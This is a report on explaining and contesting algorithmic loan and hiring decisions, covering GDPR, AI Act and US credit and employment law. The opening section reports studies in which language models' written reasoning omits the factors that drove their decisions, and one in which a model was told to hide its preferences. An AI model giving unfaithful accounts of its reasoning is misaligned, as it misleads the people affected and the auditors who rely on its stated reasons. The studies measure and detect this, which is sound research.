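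Reading the reasoning closely may not help either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. After the researchers removed the final statement of what the answer was based on, pairs of reasoning that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

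Planted hints are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that models also fail to mention factors that influence ordinary decisions about jobs, loans and university places. Another language model read a small sample of applications and suggested factors that might matter. The study's software then created two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and used McNemar's test to check whether the decisions favoured one version. It counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if the effect was statistically significant and the reasoning mentioned the factor in at most 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

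The table shows the largest unmentioned effect of each kind on loan approvals.

| Version favoured | Model | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 points |
| Good English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 points |

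In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, giving the ratio of debt to income as the reason, and approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own. Across all the religion pairs in which the two applications received different decisions, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. Karvonen and Marks had similarly found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning behind biased hiring recommendations.

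Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect, and some of these effects might be legitimate. For example, a lender might have a reason to consider an applicant's English, though it would need to show how that relates to repayment. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor. The researchers removed 42% of the candidate factors partly for this reason, but some flawed ones probably remained. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

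The method also misses some biases. When the researchers told a model to favour certain applicants and conceal it, the method detected 85% of the hidden preferences. It cannot test a factor that nobody suggests. Training a model to reason did not clearly reduce unmentioned biases. In loan decisions, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many as a similar model without that training.

A model that mentions race more often when explaining its decisions is not necessarily less biased. In its initial responses, Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related factor 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant to a loan and sometimes counted it in favour of a university applicant. An auditor who reads such a remark still needs to change the background, run the application again and see whether the decision changes. A lender that files a language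 model's reasons with each decision has a record of what the model wrote, but should not assume that those reasons caused the decision.

### Models simple enough to read

Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Anyone who sees the lender's three-input formula can tell that a flagged postcode counts against an applicant as much as having $12,000 less income or six fewer years in a job. Reading the formula requires no sampling, and the lender cannot hide the penalty by choosing a different comparison group. Slack and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because explanations added afterwards may not match what a model does.

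The other methods also work better on simple models. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP gives an exact description of a model when each input affects the score separately. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews proofs that finding the closest counterfactual is computationally hard for models that combine many smaller ones, and for most single models. Decision trees are an exception, as are models in which raising an input can only push the result in one direction. For the harder types, software usually returns a valid counterfactual with no guarantee that it is the closest, which gives a provider more room to choose which counterfactual to give.

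A simple model also makes some lies detectable. Suppose a bank claims that its model adds up weighted inputs, but its explanations imply that it approves women only above $50,000 and men only below that amount. Hinns and colleagues point out that no model that adds up weighted inputs could do this, so applicants who pooled their explanations could prove the claim false.

The main objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee note that the growth of large datasets has increased the benefits of complex models, and a less accurate model may refuse more people who would have repaid. Each lender can measure the loss by training both kinds of model and comparing their profits and errors on new applicants. Hinns and colleagues observe that retail banks have long used simple scorecards, so simple models are realistic in lending, though much less so for recognising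 faces or judging free text. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that even a model with a simple formula can be unreadable if it has hundreds of inputs.

A readable model can still be unfair. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment in which restricting a model mainly to inputs that people considered fair slightly increased its racial bias and reduced its accuracy. The lender's formula includes the postcode flag but not the share of each group's applicants who have it, which is 60% for B and 18% for A. With those figures, anyone can calculate that the flag lowers B's average score by 0.36 and A's by 0.11, a difference equivalent to about $5,000 of income per applicant. If a simple model performs nearly as well as a complex one, the lender should prefer it, because outsiders can then easily check both the penalty and its effect on each group.

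## What affected people are told

The applicant who was refused a loan with a score of −0.20 does not know her score or that her postcode caused the refusal. What she can find out depends on where she lives, who calculated the score and whether a person helped make the decision. In the EU she usually has to ask for an explanation. In the United States the lender must send her its reasons or tell her that she can request them. Neither system entitles her to a comparison between groups, which she would need to show bias.

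### Who must explain a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. It must then have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them and, for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company normally has a month to answer a request.

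Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that the rule does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, as long as the employee does not simply approve the recommendation without considering it. The applicant usually can't tell whether the employee considered it.

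The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, closed part of this gap in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. A lender had refused a woman a loan after Schufa sent it negative information about her. Schufa told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the bureau would owe no explanation because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not give one because it generally does not know how the bureau calculates its scores.

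The judgment does not define "strongly". The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so it is unclear whether a bank that refuses, say, 60% of people with low scores would meet that test.

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has required national laws to let borrowers request a clear explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer also takes part. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, so rulings on the GDPR are a good guide to what lenders will have to explain.

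### What counts as a meaningful explanation

In the most important of those rulings, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, however, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

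An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what a woman would need to check a company's assessment of her, including her data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after her score.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its ruling of 27 February 2025, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The court rejected a detailed account of every step for the same reason, and it did not accept a model's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. A counterfactual explanation,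 which tells people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, may be enough.

This standard is more useful to people who want to understand a refusal than to people who suspect bias. A court might accept a notice that listed the applicant's three inputs and gave the income she needed but did not disclose that a different postcode would also have reversed the decision.

The court was firmer about secrecy. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The same procedure applies to other people's data, including the list of scores that the expert wanted. The list was the best means in the case of checking whether the company treated similar people alike,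 but the authority or court would see it first and might not let the customer see it.

An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer a better explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to act. She waited more than five years after the court's decision for a ruling on what the company had to tell her.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

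Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it includes decisions in which a human took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it would matter most outside consumer credit, for example when a manager rejects a job applicant with a low score.

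It is unclear when Article 86 began to apply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, people have been able to use Article 86 since August.

However, Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk, has been postponed to 2 December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before that date, which include all those in use now, unless the design changes significantly from then on.

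The second reading is more convincing, although the regulation does not expressly settle the point. Someone refused credit in December 2026 can cite Article 86 in a complaint but should base the claim on the GDPR or the credit directive.

The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the original cut-off for older systems was 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed it by 16 months, to December 2027, for systems such as credit scoring. If the invented lender keeps its present model without significantly redesigning it, its applicants may never gain rights under Article 86. But public authorities must make such systems comply by 2 August 2030.

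### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and it can either state its reasons then or tell the applicant how to request them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau left the duty to give reasons in place when it removed disparate impact from its fair-lending regulation.

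The regulation's official commentary suggests two ways to pick the reasons for a refusal from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who barely passed. The table applies both methods to the refused applicant, with invented figures for the applicants who barely passed.

| Input | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
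|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Postcode | −0.60 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Years in job | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Total | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost 0.42 points on postcode and 0.10 each on income and time in the job. These are also her SHAP values. Compared with people who just passed, she did slightly better on income and time in the job, so postcode is the only reason left. Postcode ranks first under both methods, and the commentary forbids a lender to omit a principal reason. On this point, US law protects her better than a single counterfactual about income would. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "area of residence" would be enough.

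The duty to give reasons covers refusals and some other unfavourable credit decisions. But if a lender offers a smaller loan or a low credit limit and the customer accepts, the law generally does not treat this as a refusal that needs reasons.

A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can get a free copy of the file and dispute mistakes, which the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. These rights help people whose file contains someone else's debt, but they would not help the refused applicant, because the lender scored only what she wrote on her application form and all of it was true.

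### Hiring scores and the suit against Eightfold

US employers generally don't have to tell rejected applicants why they rejected them. If an employer uses a consumer report, however, it must get the applicant's permission first. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must also give them a copy and a summary of their rights. These requirements apply to a vendor's hiring score only if the score counts as a consumer report.

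In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in California. They allege that the company gathers information about applicants, rates their likely success from zero to five and sells the results to employers. They say it does this without giving applicants the notices and access the law requires. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

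The law's broad definition of a consumer report includes information about someone's character or personal characteristics supplied for use in hiring by a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others. The applicants' case is stronger if Eightfold adds data from elsewhere and forms its own assessment than if it only supplies software that employers use to analyse their own applicants' files. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that algorithmic hiring scores could be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

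Even if the applicants won, people would have only part of what they need to contest bias. The right to dispute a report covers its accuracy and completeness. An applicant can prove that a vendor recorded the wrong job title, but it is much harder to prove that a rating of two and a half stars is inaccurate. Disclosing many scores could still help, because applicants from different groups could compare them.

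State and local laws mostly require notice that an automated tool is being used, not an explanation of its decision. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants when they use AI in recruitment or hiring. New York City requires at least ten business days' notice before an employer uses certain automated tools on candidates who live there. California's privacy rules go further. From January 2027, businesses they cover must give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions and, on request, explain its logic and the result. California's requirements apply only if the technology fully or substantially replaces human judgement, and they exempt much of the personal data that banks hold.

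### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, reported a tenfold difference between his limit and his wife's. Customer service staff could not explain the limits, and Hansson said they blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not use sex in its decisions. This was a weak defence, because other inputs can act as proxies for sex.

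The New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed the bank's records on nearly 400,000 applicants and published its findings in March 2021. It found no evidence of discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. The department also explained that couples could receive very different limits because lenders assess people individually, although many people had assumed that sharing money meant sharing a credit profile. Someone who has only been an authorised user on a spouse's card may have a much thinner credit record than the spouse.

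The review is far better evidence than the complaints, which came from a small number of couples who had noticed a difference. But its central comparison does not show whether the credit characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage, for instance because more of a household's accounts are in the husband's name. The finding that the bank did not break fair-lending law could be correct even if the credit system still treats some wives as if they were new to credit.

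The department did criticise the bank's customer service and transparency. Customers received near-instant decisions without a clear account of how the bank reached them, and those who objected had no good way to get a decision reconsidered. The duty to give reasons for a refusal did not help many of them, because the bank had approved them with a low limit. An explanation that mentioned a customer's short individual credit history might have settled some complaints within days, but the public had to wait 16 months for the department's report.

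### Two notices for one refusal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define a decision as contestable when the person has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. That is more than the law usually requires. The invented lender could meet the core of its US duty with a notice like this one:

> We cannot approve your loan application. Our main reasons were your area of residence, your income and your length of employment. Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating based on race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. The agency that oversees our compliance is named below.

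A notice like the following would let her contest bias. It uses the earlier figures for a case in which the postcode flag applies mainly to group B.

> We used a computer model to refuse your loan application, and no member of staff reviewed it. You scored −0.20 and needed 0. We used three facts: your income of $42,000, your three years in your current job, and your postcode, which we flag because past borrowers there often defaulted. If any of these is wrong, you can tell us and we will score you again. The flag lowered your score by 0.60, and without it we would have approved your loan. We would also have approved it if you had earned $46,000 or had spent five years in this job. Each figure assumes everything else stays the same, and changing jobs would lower your score. We will use this model until at least 30 June. We flag the postcodes of 60% of applicants from group B and 18% from group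 A. Among applicants with your income and time in work, we approve 40% from group B and 82% from group A. You can ask our appeals officer, who can approve your loan, to review this decision. You can send evidence that the flag does not fit your case, such as a record of rent payments. We will answer in writing within 30 days. We will keep your data and this version of the model for two years in case you complain to the regulator.

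The first notice is accurate and lists the postcode first, but "area of residence" could mean that she moved recently or lives outside the lender's territory. The second notice lets her check the facts, see that the postcode alone was decisive, and see whom the flag affects. She can use those figures to argue that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages group B, and the lender would have to justify the rule. She may still lose, because the flag may predict defaults well enough to be lawful.

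The percentages are the most important addition, because no explanation of her own score could have included them. They are also the information a lender is least likely to volunteer. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count as one sign of discrimination.

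Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that tell affected people the limits of the advice they receive. They argue that the provider should be responsible for stating these limits, and suggest that the cards could also help companies meet the AI Act's transparency duties.

### Whether explanations help people notice bias

Experiments give some support for the second notice and little for the first. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) had people make decisions with help from biased models. Explanations helped participants notice bias when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy. The explanations also tended to make participants agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling participants about the model's bias, or about the link between the proxy and the protected characteristic, helped them recognize unfairness and make fairer decisions.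 The percentages in the second notice give people the same kind of information.

The kind of explanation also affects how fair a model seems. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed 160 people explanations of a model that predicted reoffending. Explanations of a particular case, such as a statement that the prediction would have changed if the person's race were different, were better at exposing unequal treatment of similar people. General explanations of how the model worked tended to make it seem fairer.

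An explanation can also increase people's trust in a system when that trust is unwarranted. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this with law students and a bail model that relied on race and gender. When the explanation omitted race and gender and listed correlated, more acceptable inputs instead, the students were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model. In a smaller experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019), explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

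People who are suspicious of a model do not always overrule it in the right cases. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to identify people's occupations from short biographies with the help of a model that explained its recommendations by highlighting words. Participants overruled the model more often when the highlighted words were obviously about gender, and relied on it more when the words seemed relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

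Most participants in these experiments were judging decisions about other people, so the results may not apply to people with something at stake, such as someone who has just been refused a loan. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was larger than that of learning it was strongly biased against some groups. A lender therefore cannot infer that its model is fair because its customers are satisfied. A regulator should check whether a notice helps people spot a planted bias, because a misleading notice could score well in a survey of how fair it seems.

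### Whether people have a right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a moral right to an explanation because they need one to look after their own interests in institutions that hold power over them. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't plan for future decisions or object to past ones. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that, in practice, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

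Huang and Grote report that some critics (Taylor; Karlan and Kugelberg) think this demand asks for more openness than people expect from service companies, public policy or even good science. Making the demand of algorithms but not of human officials would be a double standard, and it could push institutions towards human decisions that are no better. US credit law avoids this problem by requiring every lender to give reasons, however it decides.

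Other critics doubt that explanations can do what supporters want. Taylor argues that they may miss what made the difference, and Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret them. A third group accepts that the right exists but thinks looking after one's own interests is not enough to justify it.

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes of explanation: assessing whether an organisation should use the model at all (justification), helping a person get a better decision next time (recourse), and helping them overturn the last decision (contestability). A counterfactual explanation, such as how a different income would have changed the decision, is useful for recourse. Huang and Grote are pessimistic about its value for contesting decisions, especially when the fault lies in the data or the computation.

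For example, if the refused applicant had really spent six years in her job but the lender had recorded three, her correct score would be 0.10 − 0.60 + 0.60 = 0.10, enough for a loan. A notice that she needed to earn $46,000 would be correct for the data on file but would give her no hint of the mistake, which she could spot at once in a copy of those data.

By the same distinction, looking for disparities is mainly part of justifying a model, so it should fall mainly to developers and the organisations that use the model. Those developers and organisations have to show that it is reliable and fair, whereas a person contesting a decision has to find the error. The right to an explanation is well founded as a way to correct mistakes and challenge suspect inputs, but it is a poor substitute for testing because it relies on refused applicants to discover a pattern that only the lender can see.

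### Gaming, privacy and cost

Companies object that people will use explanations to game the system. Some changes that loan applicants make in response are harmless or welcome, such as earning more. Others improve the score without making repayment more likely, such as giving a cousin's address in a postcode the system doesn't flag. Lenders can reduce this risk by checking documents, and in the United States they already have to disclose their principal reasons for denying credit.

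The risk grows if people can question the model repeatedly. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, so the refused applicant could ask what would happen with a different postcode. The limit matters because the lender's formula has three weights and a constant, so anyone who saw the scores for four well-chosen cases could work it out. Yes-or-no answers reveal less, but ten of them could still narrow a $100,000 range of possible income cut-offs to about $100. Five would be enough to test the three inputs and would reveal much less.

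Privacy is a stronger objection to reporting group figures than to explaining an applicant's own score to her. If only two people from a small minority applied from one district, and the lender published that it had refused both, their neighbours could learn the result. The lender can prevent this by reporting only on groups above a minimum size and combining several months of applications.

The cost depends mainly on how many people ask for a review. The lender refused 360 of its 1,400 applicants under its original model. If 10% of them asked and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 18 hours and cost $1,080 at $60 an hour, compared with a profit of $416,000 on the same applicants. Calculating the counterfactuals adds little, though keeping old versions of the model and testing it by group costs more. On the same assumptions, an employer that rejects 1,000 people for one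 position would need 50 hours of reviews. It could reasonably send everyone the automated explanation and reserve human review for people who identify a wrong fact or a suspect input.

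## What regulators and courts are shown

A regulator or a court can demand records that a refused applicant never sees, such as other people's scores and the models the builder rejected. What an operator must produce depends on the legal claim. In the United States, a disparate impact claim requires the most evidence about a model. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible, so most of the pressure to produce such evidence now comes from private lawsuits and the states.

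### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) summarises the order of proof that Congress added to the law in 1991. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

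To prove the disparity, a claimant challenging a hiring model needs a record of each applicant's group, job, date, model version, score, threshold and result. A list of the people hired is not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that relied on the high share of nonwhite workers in a company's cannery jobs and their low share in its other jobs, because those figures did not identify the practice responsible. A claimant can isolate a model's effect by counting who remains after each stage, or by rerunning the process without the model's recommendation. If nobody can separate the parts of a hiring process, Title VII lets the claimant challenge the whole process as one practice. An employer that keeps no records of each stage may have to defend the whole process.

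The business justification usually depends on a validation study, which tests whether a selection method measures something that matters for the job. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines accept three kinds of evidence: a correlation between scores and job performance, a test that samples the work itself (such as a typing test for a typist), or proof that the test measures a trait the job requires. Most machine-learning models rely on correlation. Suppose a model correctly predicts, for 80% of call-centre recruits, whether their managers will rate them highly. That accuracy justifies the model only if the ratings reflect how well people do the job, so the employer should also compare the ratings with a measure such as the number of calls resolved, separately for each group. The employer will have no performance records for the people it rejected, the same problem the lender had with refused borrowers.

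The most useful evidence about whether a fairer alternative was available is a record of the company's search for one, listing each candidate model's accuracy, cost and disparity and the reason for rejecting it. This record helps a company that adopted a fairer model, but hurts a company that found one and shelved it. Because the law refers to an employer that "refuses" an alternative, some companies may prefer not to look for one. That is risky because a claimant's expert with the same data may find it anyway.

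### What goes into a bias report

A usable bias report gives an outsider enough detail to repeat the test and challenge the decisions that followed. The lender's might contain these entries, which use the earlier figures and a few invented details:

| Part of the report | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The model decides applications for personal loans and approves scores of 60 or more. |
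| Population | 1,470 applications from January to March 2025, all under one version of the model and one threshold |
| Definition and reason | People who would repay should have approval rates within five points of each other. The lender chose this in December 2024 because its repayment records are reliable. |
| Group data and gaps | 1,400 applicants stated their group on a separate form. The other 70 did not, and the lender approved 49 of them. |
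| Results and uncertainty | Approval rates were 80% for A and 60% for B, a ratio of 0.75 (95% range 0.69 to 0.82). Among people who would repay, the estimate is 90% for both groups, but B's could be anywhere from 82% to 96%. |
| Cause | Income. At similar incomes, the groups had equal approval rates. |
| Alternatives tried | 200 models. One made the same profit with a ratio of 0.83, but its approval rates for people who would repay were 5.4 points apart. |
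| Decision | The credit committee kept the current model because the alternative exceeded the five-point limit. |

Readers can use the entry on missing group data to work out how much the missing data could change the impact ratio. Of the applicants who gave no group, 21 were refused and 49 were approved. The ratio would be 0.70 if all those refused belonged to B and all those approved belonged to A, and 0.82 if the groups were reversed.

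A claimant would probably attack the last entry. The alternative cost nothing and reduced the disparity in approvals, and the lender rejected it because of a limit it had set itself. The lender could answer that it would refuse more of A's good borrowers under the alternative. A court might not accept that answer, but it could see the choice and the reason for it, which a report that gave only the 90% figures would have left out.

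Companies may hesitate to write such a report because their opponents could obtain it. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) advises employers to run these analyses through their lawyers, so that attorney–client privilege can keep them confidential. Confidentiality encourages candour inside the company, but the company generally has to give up the privilege if it wants to rely on the report in court. US credit law also protects certain voluntary tests if the lender corrects any likely violation they reveal. The protection covers tests that generate new information, such as sending paired applicants to a branch, but not a statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally test a model.

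### The opinion of 9 June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote its opinion at the request of the EEOC's chair. The office concluded that the commission's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional because it can make employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, so the government may neither discriminate by race nor push employers to do so. It says disparate-impact liability creates this pressure, because almost every selection method affects some group more than another and the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to balance the numbers selected from each group. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White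 candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

The Office does not reject disparate impact altogether. It would keep it as a way to expose practices that probably reflect hidden intent, and it changes what each side has to prove:

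| Step | What the Office would require |
|---|---|
| Disparity | The claimant must show that the particular practice caused the gap, and must allege facts supporting this from the start of the case. |
| Business justification | The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose. Tests and background checks count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job. |
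| Alternative | The claimant must prove that the alternative works just as well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. |

Almost any trained model would meet this standard of justification, because training selects inputs that predict something the employer has asked for. Meeting the standard can therefore establish very little, as the hospital algorithm shows. Title VII did not apply to that algorithm, but by the same reasoning, predicting cost was a rational way to serve a valid purpose. If the company had defined its purpose as finding expensive patients, the model trained on the health-based label would have failed as an alternative, because it was worse at finding them.

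The requirement for an equally good alternative would also be hard to meet. Upstart and its monitor had full access to the lender's model and data and still could not agree whether a small loss of accuracy mattered. An outside claimant could rarely settle the question beyond reasonable debate.

### Replies to the constitutional objection

Former leaders of the EEOC, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and passes over the majority's way of reconciling the two kinds of claim. The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*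 (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The former leaders reply that *Callais* concerned a very different matter, the deliberate use of race to draw electoral districts.

They also say the Office offers no evidence that employers respond to the law by choosing people by race. *Ricci* is at least one example, though the courts stopped the employer in that case. Through interviews, Black and colleagues found pressure in the opposite direction among lenders, many of which avoided searching for fairer models because they feared a claim of disparate treatment.

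An employer that can easily show its test is valid has little reason to balance its hiring by race. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 pieces of documentation that the 1978 guidelines call essential for a validation study based on correlation, and concludes that this burden pushes employers towards racial balancing. That complaint is reasonable for a small firm with a paper test, but weaker for the vendor of a hiring model, which already has the scores and needs performance data to build the model.

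Two of the opinion's positions are also hard to reconcile. The Office says that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if the employer takes it to change the racial balance. It also accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally good alternative that reduces a racial disparity. An employer that switches to an alternative model because its disparity is smaller seems to have the motive that the Office condemns.

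An opinion of this kind is not law, and Husch Blackwell points out that this one does not amend Title VII, overrule the Supreme Court or bind federal courts. It does not cover age discrimination, because the Constitution treats classification by age less strictly than classification by race.

### The guidelines behind the four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and the EEOC is now withdrawing its support in two parts. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule on the interpretive part, which includes the standards for validation, in November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. The EEOC is handling the record-keeping requirements, including the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race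 and sex, in a separate proposal open to public comment.

The EEOC's withdrawal would not change how other agencies use the guidelines, but some are also moving away from them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed references to the guidelines from the federal hiring rules, citing the June opinion.

The change removes a recognised way for private employers to defend a test, but they could still have to defend one. National Law Review notes that courts have long treated the guidelines' methods as the accepted way to prove business necessity, and may continue to. Testers can also still calculate impact ratios and their uncertainty. An employer that discards its validation records because the agency no longer asks for them could lose its best evidence.

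### Lending after the change to Regulation B

The change in credit law goes further and rejects disparate impact completely. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes this test and adds that the Act does not provide for one. The new commentary allows neutral criteria unless they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

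Under this rule, the invented lender's postcode flag is lawful if the lender uses it only because past borrowers in the flagged postcodes often defaulted, even if it mainly affects group B, but unlawful if the lender chose it to exclude members of group B. Approval rates could be identical in both cases, so an investigator would need the builders' messages, meeting notes and records of rejected inputs. The lender's reaction to a bias test could also be evidence, for example if staff learned whom the flag affected and then gave it more weight for no business reason.

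The CFPB reasons that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but, unlike the employment and housing laws, does not mention the effects of a practice. The old rule relied on the Act's legislative history, in which a 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The agency gives more weight to the Act's wording. It also worries that under the old rule lenders would take race into account to limit their liability. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and many critics called disparate impact an important tool for dealing with AI.

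The revised commentary also states that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". A formula does treat identical inputs identically, but that does not show whether someone chose those inputs as proxies for protected characteristics.

Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and two companies that test lending models, sued in May to overturn the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the Court may well agree with the agency. Mortgage lenders face a further risk because the Supreme Court decided in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

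### What private claimants and states can still do

Job applicants can still sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC, which can let them go to court even if it doesn't support their claim. But they then lose the help of an agency that can investigate before it sues, and they have to find a lawyer and enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss.

State authorities can investigate too. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. One concerned a model that used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The company did not admit breaking the law, but it also agreed to test its models and report to the state.

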